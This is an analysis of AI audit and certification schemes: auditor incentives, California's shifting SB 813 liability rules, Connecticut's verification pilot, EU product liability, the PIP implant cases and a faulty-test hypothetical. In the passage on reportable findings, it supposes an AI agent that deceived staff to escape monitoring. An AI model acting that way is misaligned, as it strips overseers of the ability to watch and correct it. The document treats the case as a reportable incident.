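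A fund would still leave some conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors may own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one later. The proposed fund would also start within the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers. These developers could not easily reward an individual auditor, but they might press the fund to keep all audits lenient. A compulsory levy would be safer than contributions that companies could threaten to stop.

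An overseer would address the quality of auditors' work. The US model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions from it in consulting fees. The board sets standards for audits of listed companies, inspects accounting firms and can punish them. But listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, so copying the board would make lenient audits riskier for auditors without removing their incentive to please clients.

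Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a similar body for AI. They argue that fixed standards quickly become obsolete and standards written by industry lack credibility. Their board would keep revising audit methods and have auditors examine a developer's training process and safety culture as well as the finished model. The paper relies on comparisons with aviation, nuclear power and medicines rather than on evidence from AI audits, but its case for frequent revision is strong. ARI would give the government a larger role, with officials examining each major developer themselves and accredited private verifiers only adding to that work.

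An overseer should also check whether audits cover the right subjects. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could ignore the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites as an example New York City's 2021 law on auditing hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A scheme therefore has to base the scope of its audits on the harms it is meant to prevent, and the audited company should not be able to narrow that scope.

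Assessing a system against a defined standard can still provide a strong basis for action, such as blocking its sale, while broader investigation can reveal where established methods fall short (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2025). A shared audit could do both by using the fixed tests for the legal decision and reserving some of the auditors' time for problems that neither set of criteria anticipated. The overseer could then update the legal tests to cover any new problems the auditors find.

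## Who is liable when one audit supports two certificates

An overseer can discipline a careless auditor, but that does not compensate anyone the audited system has injured. An injured person will usually sue the developer first, and the developer will want the court to take its certificates into account. Californian legislators have changed their minds several times about how much weight a court should give those certificates.

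### California: from immunity to evidence

In March 2025, SB 813 gave developers of certified AI an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves it. The defence covered personal injury and property damage if the model or application was certified when the injury happened. It excluded only intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and suggested that a certificate could become a strategic asset.

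The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the bill's liability protection near-total immunity. In the committee's example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The only possible defendant the committee could think of was the attorney general, who had designated the certifier.

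The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. Companies that only used the AI lost their protection, and a plaintiff could rebut the presumption with admissible evidence. The presumption would probably not have helped against a strict product liability claim, which requires the plaintiff to prove a defect but not carelessness.

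By January 2026 the presumption was gone too. An analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists no liability rule among the bill's provisions, although its note on court costs still describes the old one. TechNet, which had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that the bill lacked clear incentives.

A weaker rule appeared in July. Under an amendment described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the fact that someone had audited a system against a standard published under the bill would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the system had caused harm. The enacted law, as posted on the bill-tracking website GovBuddy, keeps that phrase but requires the standard to be "identified" rather than published, and no longer specifies that the audit must be of the system that caused the harm.

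The first change creates the bigger problem. As of July, the state was going to publish two tiers of standards, so a court could have seen which tier a developer had met. The enacted law has no tiers, and the Business Software Alliance objected that it does not establish who identifies a standard, by what process, or how a court should decide whether the standard fits the case.

The clause also refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A plaintiff could use it to show that Ashdown commissioned an audit, read the unfavourable findings and released the model anyway. Mondaq's commentary says the meaning is unclear but expects courts to treat an audit as a possible mitigating factor. That is plausible if the audit was favourable and covered the cause of the harm. But Californian courts could probably have considered such an audit without the clause, which does not exempt audit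 reports from the ordinary rules of evidence.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's rule is more precise. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot, running from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs to verify AI models. The Senate replaced an earlier bill's safe harbour programme with a first version of the pilot, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

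Under the act, evidence that an IVO has verified a model is "admissible solely in a civil action brought by a private party". The claim must be for personal injury or property damage, and the evidence counts only to the extent that the case concerns a harm or risk within the verification's state-approved scope. In an enforcement action by the attorney general or a state agency, the evidence is inadmissible and cannot "give rise to any presumption, inference or defense".

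Suppose an IVO has verified Ashdown's home assistant only for its resistance to hackers. Ashdown can show the jury the verification if a hacker unlocks a customer's door through the assistant and wrecks the house, but not if the assistant gives dangerous medical advice. It can't use the verification against the attorney general in either case.

A developer loses this benefit if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misled the IVO, or failed to carry out a corrective action that the IVO required. Under the clumsy drafting, the whole rule "shall not apply" in these cases, which, read literally, would also lift the ban on using the evidence against the state. In an official analysis, the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) more sensibly interprets the exceptions as making the evidence inadmissible. Judges will still have a practical problem, because whether Ashdown was reckless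 may be the very issue at trial.

| Rule | Who can use it | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Anyone sued over certified AI | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Developers | Presumption of reasonable care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| SB 813, January 2026 | Nobody | None |
| SB 813, July 2026 | Either side | Audit of the system against a published standard is relevant but not conclusive |
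| SB 813 as enacted | Either side | Audit against an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive |
| Connecticut pilot | Mainly developers | Verification is admissible in some private lawsuits, within its scope, and has no effect against the state |

The consumer protection department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. Few injury claims involving a verified model will have reached a jury by then, so the evaluation can show whether developers wanted verification, but probably not how verification affected court cases.

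### Whether courts should reward a voluntary certificate

The argument for rewarding audited developers with legal protection is that demand for audits is weak. A careful developer pays for an audit that a careless competitor avoids, and customers may not notice the difference. Legal protection would give developers another reason to pay. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argued that the bill would align business incentives with lower legal risk, though Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifiers.

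The main objection is that protection from lawsuits weakens the incentive to keep improving after certification. Suppose Ashdown discovers a new precaution that costs $1 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $2.5 million of expected harm a year. If victims normally recover 60% of their losses, the precaution saves Ashdown $1.5 million a year and is worth buying. Ashdown would have no financial reason to buy it if a presumption halved what victims recover, because the saving would fall to $750,000, or under the March 2025 defence, which would reduce the saving to zero.

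A good certifier might require the precaution, but only if it knew about it. The reward therefore works better for known dangers than for newly discovered ones. The Senate committee similarly warned of "check-the-box" safety. It also thought that users of certified AI would avoid looking for problems, since ignorance would protect them from a charge of intentional misconduct.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, proposed relying instead on courts' existing ability to consider whether a company followed a good industry standard. A company could use a certifier's rigorous standard to argue that it took reasonable care, and victims would keep the right to argue that a standard was poor.

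The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, argued that telling courts an audit is relevant could push companies into buying audits defensively. It asked the legislature to say that the absence of an audit cannot by itself prove negligence. The enacted law does not include this provision, although it rules out liability based solely on failure to meet a standard. Mondaq's commentary advises developers to document their decision about a voluntary audit, which suggests that they do face this pressure.

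Connecticut's compromise is better. A jury can hear about a certificate that addresses the harm in question, the victim can challenge the audit behind it, and a private certifier's opinion does not restrict the state. For a higher-tier certificate, the jury should also hear its criteria, because exceeding the legal minimum on data privacy is not evidence of care in preventing fires.

### How a certificate can hurt its holder

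A certificate may also raise the standard that a court applies. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover a company's own losses, so a bank would need another kind of claim if an AI agent attacked its systems.

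A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts assess those expectations objectively and consider how the manufacturer presented the product. If Ashdown advertises that its home assistant exceeds the legal minimum for security, a court might conclude that the public was entitled to expect more than that minimum. A precise certificate carries less of this risk because "blocked 99% of attacks in a published test" creates a narrower expectation than "certified secure".

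Under the directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Failing a purely voluntary criterion does not trigger this presumption. A shared audit should therefore record clearly which findings concern legal requirements. A vague entry such as "security: non-compliant" could lead a court to presume a defect when the product failed only a voluntary criterion.

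The second danger is the audit file. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets, but it presumes a defect if Ashdown withholds evidence it has to disclose. In the United States, the parties to a lawsuit can generally demand each other's relevant documents before trial. A more thorough voluntary audit gives them more to find. California's AB 1405 also requires reports to describe remedies for any deficiencies and whether the company followed its own safety standards. If Ashdown leaves one of those deficiencies uncorrected for a year, a plaintiff can use the report as written proof that Ashdown knew about it.

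Ashdown is unlikely to be able to keep a shared audit report secret by having its lawyers commission it. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and had shared the report with regulators and its accountant. An audit meant to satisfy a regulator and a certifier looks even less like confidential legal advice. Ashdown could still ask its lawyers for separate advice about the findings.

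The third danger is a finding that Ashdown has to report. Suppose the law requires auditors to sample ten incident records and the voluntary scheme requires thirty. In the twenty-fourth record, the team discovers that an AI agent deceived staff to escape monitoring. If this counts as a critical safety incident, Ashdown has 72 hours to report it in Illinois, even though the legal audit alone would have missed it. In the EU, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the AI Act must correct it immediately, and must inform the authorities if the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Ashdown could violate it by continuing to advertise a certificate it knew to be wrong.

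These dangers will discourage some companies from seeking a higher-tier certificate, but that doesn't justify keeping audit findings secret in court, because the people injured by the system have the strongest claim to see them. A better protection than secrecy would be to give companies a short period to fix and report problems found through a voluntary audit without a regulatory fine, while victims kept their right to sue.

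### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Auditors are harder to sue than developers, as a long dispute over breast implants shows. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. EU law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system and examine the design, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do this. The approved design used medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French authorities discovered this in 2010, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison for fraud. PIP had collapsed, so victims who wanted compensation turned to TÜV Rheinland.

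One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012 on medical advice. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The firm had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and had never examined its business records or ordered tests of finished implants. Schmitt argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone.

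She lost in two German courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what duties a notified body had, and whether those duties existed to protect patients. On 16 February 2017, in case C-219/15, the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that a notified body's work was meant to protect the people who would use the devices, but that whether they could claim damages for a careless breach depended on national law.

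Schmitt lost again in June 2017, because the German court found no sign of non-compliance that should have prompted TÜV Rheinland to investigate further. But the same court ruled more favourably for claimants in February 2020, when a public health insurer was trying to recover the cost of operations on women with PIP implants. It held that the medical-device rules on notified bodies protected patients, so a patient could in principle sue a body that carelessly broke those rules. It sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had done so.

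The French courts took a different route:

- In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by distributors and more than 1,600 women.
- In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision.
- In January 2017 the Toulon court found against the firm in another case and awarded about 20,000 women €3,000 each, or €60 million in all, as interim compensation.
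- In October 2018 France's Court of Cassation set aside the 2015 ruling and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal.
- In May 2021 the Paris court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, in a case involving about 2,700 women. Litigation over the firm's liability and the women's compensation continued.

The French claimants relied heavily on PIP's purchasing records, which showed that it had bought too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it and that its audits had met the legal requirements.

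German and French courts thus disagreed about whether the same auditor had taken enough care. An AI auditor working across Europe faces the same uncertainty, because in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on negligence claims over AI. The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical-device manufacturers. The AI Act requires periodic audits of providers, but none has to be unannounced.

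A shared audit could also expose an auditor to more liability. TÜV Rheinland escaped liability to Schmitt because it had no warning. If the voluntary part of an audit uncovers suspicious records, the auditor has been warned and cannot safely ignore them when deciding on the statutory certificate. This is good for users, but auditors will charge for the extra risk.

### When an American certifier owes a duty

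American courts often start with section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It covers anyone who provides a service to a client that they should recognise as necessary to protect someone else. If the provider is careless and that other person suffers physical harm, the provider can be liable in any of three situations: the carelessness increased the risk of harm, the provider had taken over a duty that the client owed the victim, or the harm happened because the client or the victim relied on the provider.

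Reliance is usually the most natural argument against an AI auditor. If Ashdown releases a model because the auditor reported that it could not help with cyberattacks, Ashdown relied on the audit, even if the victim had never heard of it. Increased risk is harder to show, because a bad test normally leaves the model as dangerous as it was. The second situation might apply if Ashdown had handed all its safety testing to the auditor.

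A certifier's liability also depends on what it agreed to do. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the effects of silicone for the manufacturer, Dow Corning. California's Supreme Court rejected the claim because the research was too remote from any undertaking to make the implants safe. An auditor that tests a model only for biological risk would have a similar defense against a claim about a cyberattack.

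*Hanberry v. Hearst* deals with a certifier that speaks directly to the public. Zayda Hanberry bought a pair of shoes that carried the seal of Hearst's magazine *Good Housekeeping*, then slipped on a vinyl floor and was injured. She claimed that the shoes were dangerously slippery and that Hearst had tested them carelessly or not at all. In 1969 a California appeal court allowed her to sue for negligent misrepresentation, because Hearst had endorsed the shoes for its own profit and encouraged buyers to rely on its seal.

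The court rejected strict liability, however. Hearst might be liable for carelessly endorsing a bad design, but not for a manufacturing defect in a single pair. For AI, the equivalent distinction would probably be between a weakness in the version the certifier examined and one that a developer or customer introduced later. That distinction is easier to draw if the certificate names the version and date.

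Both rules mainly concern physical harm. A bank that loses money because it trusted an AI certificate would find it harder to sue in California. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that a financial auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, although people the auditor intended to influence can sue over negligent misstatements. The bank would therefore have a much stronger claim if it relied on a public certificate designed to win over banks than if it relied on an audit report addressed to the developer.

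### One faulty test, two certificates

Suppose that in 2029 a fictional company, Ashdown, sells a gas boiler in Germany with an AI system that shuts off the gas when it detects a fault. The law allows the system to miss up to 1% of faults in a standard test, and a voluntary scheme allows up to 0.1%. A notified body runs 10,000 simulated faults and records 5 misses, or 0.05%. It issues the statutory certificate and sends the results to the scheme's owner, which issues the voluntary one.

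The test rig recorded 300 simulations of slow leaks as passes without running them. Ashdown's system would have missed 200 of them, so the true total was 205 misses, or 2.05%, and both certificates are wrong. A slow leak then injures a family and damages their home, causing €2 million in losses.

| Defendant | What the family has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ashdown | Defect, damage and a causal link, but no negligence | Ashdown may be unable to pay |
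| Auditor | A careless breach of rules that protect users, which caused the harm | German courts would have to extend the medical-device ruling to gas boilers and AI |
| Scheme owner | Its own carelessness, such as ignoring signs that the rig was faulty | It may have had good reason to trust the results |
| State | A breach of an official duty owed to the family | Supervision usually protects the public in general |

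The claim against Ashdown is the easiest. The boiler broke a mandatory safety rule, so the court would presume a defect, and the auditor's approval is no defence. If the system had missed only 40 of the slow leaks, the true miss rate would have been 0.45%, so the legal certificate would have been correct and the voluntary one wrong. The family would then lose the presumption of a defect, but could still argue that Ashdown had led buyers to expect a miss rate of no more than 0.1%.

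The auditor is in a weaker position than TÜV Rheinland was, because nobody deceived it and a competent laboratory should notice that its own rig has skipped 3% of a test. The ship cases show that it could not escape liability merely because a government had designated it. The product liability directive does not make auditors liable as such, so the family would need to rely on national negligence law.

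The scheme owner's liability depends on its role. If it only wrote the criteria, the family would have to show that it wrote them carelessly. If it reviewed the evidence, issued the certificate in its own name and licensed a mark for Ashdown's advertisements, it would look more like Hearst, at least to an American court.

Claims against the state rarely succeed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that EU banking directives gave depositors no right to compensation for poor supervision of their bank. California law protects public bodies from most claims over licensing decisions and careless inspections. A claim would be stronger if an official had learned about the faulty rig and done nothing. In the PIP affair, a French administrative court found in 2019 that the state had been too slow to act on warnings during part of 2009.

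### What contracts, insurance and separate opinions can fix

Ashdown's contract with the auditor can divide losses between them but cannot take away the family's rights. If the contract caps the auditor's liability to Ashdown at €500,000 and the family recovers €2 million from Ashdown, Ashdown can recover at most a quarter of that from the auditor. The cap does not apply if the family sues the auditor directly, and the directive prohibits Ashdown from limiting its own liability to the family by contract. A sentence in the audit report saying that nobody else may rely on it could help the auditor defend against an investor's claim, but it would help much less in an injury case, especially if Ashdown had printed the certification mark on the boiler.

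The most useful contract terms would require the auditor to keep the raw results and to tell Ashdown, the regulator and the scheme owner as soon as it discovers an error that could affect either certificate. Otherwise, one body might suspend its certificate while the other left its own in force, even though both relied on the same test.

Insurance makes it more likely that victims will be paid, but shared testing concentrates the claims on one auditor. If the same rig tested boilers for 12 manufacturers and each manufacturer's boilers caused €2 million of losses, the auditor could face €24 million of claims. A policy that paid up to €10 million a year would leave €14 million uncovered. Many professional policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a scheme should require auditors to keep cover for several years after they stop trading. Requiring developers to carry insurance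 as well would help if the auditor's cover ran out.

Separate signed opinions make it clear who decided what. The notified body would state that the boiler met the 1% legal limit, and the scheme owner would state that it met the 0.1% voluntary limit. Both organizations would name the version tested and the evidence they used. In the case with 45 misses, separate opinions would show that only the voluntary one was wrong, which would protect the person who signed the legal one.

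A second signature makes a shared test more reliable only if the second signatory repeats some of the work. If the scheme owner reran 100 randomly chosen simulations on a different rig, the sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of the 200 false passes. With only 40 false passes, the chance would fall to about 33%, and it would take roughly 500 reruns to get back to 87%.
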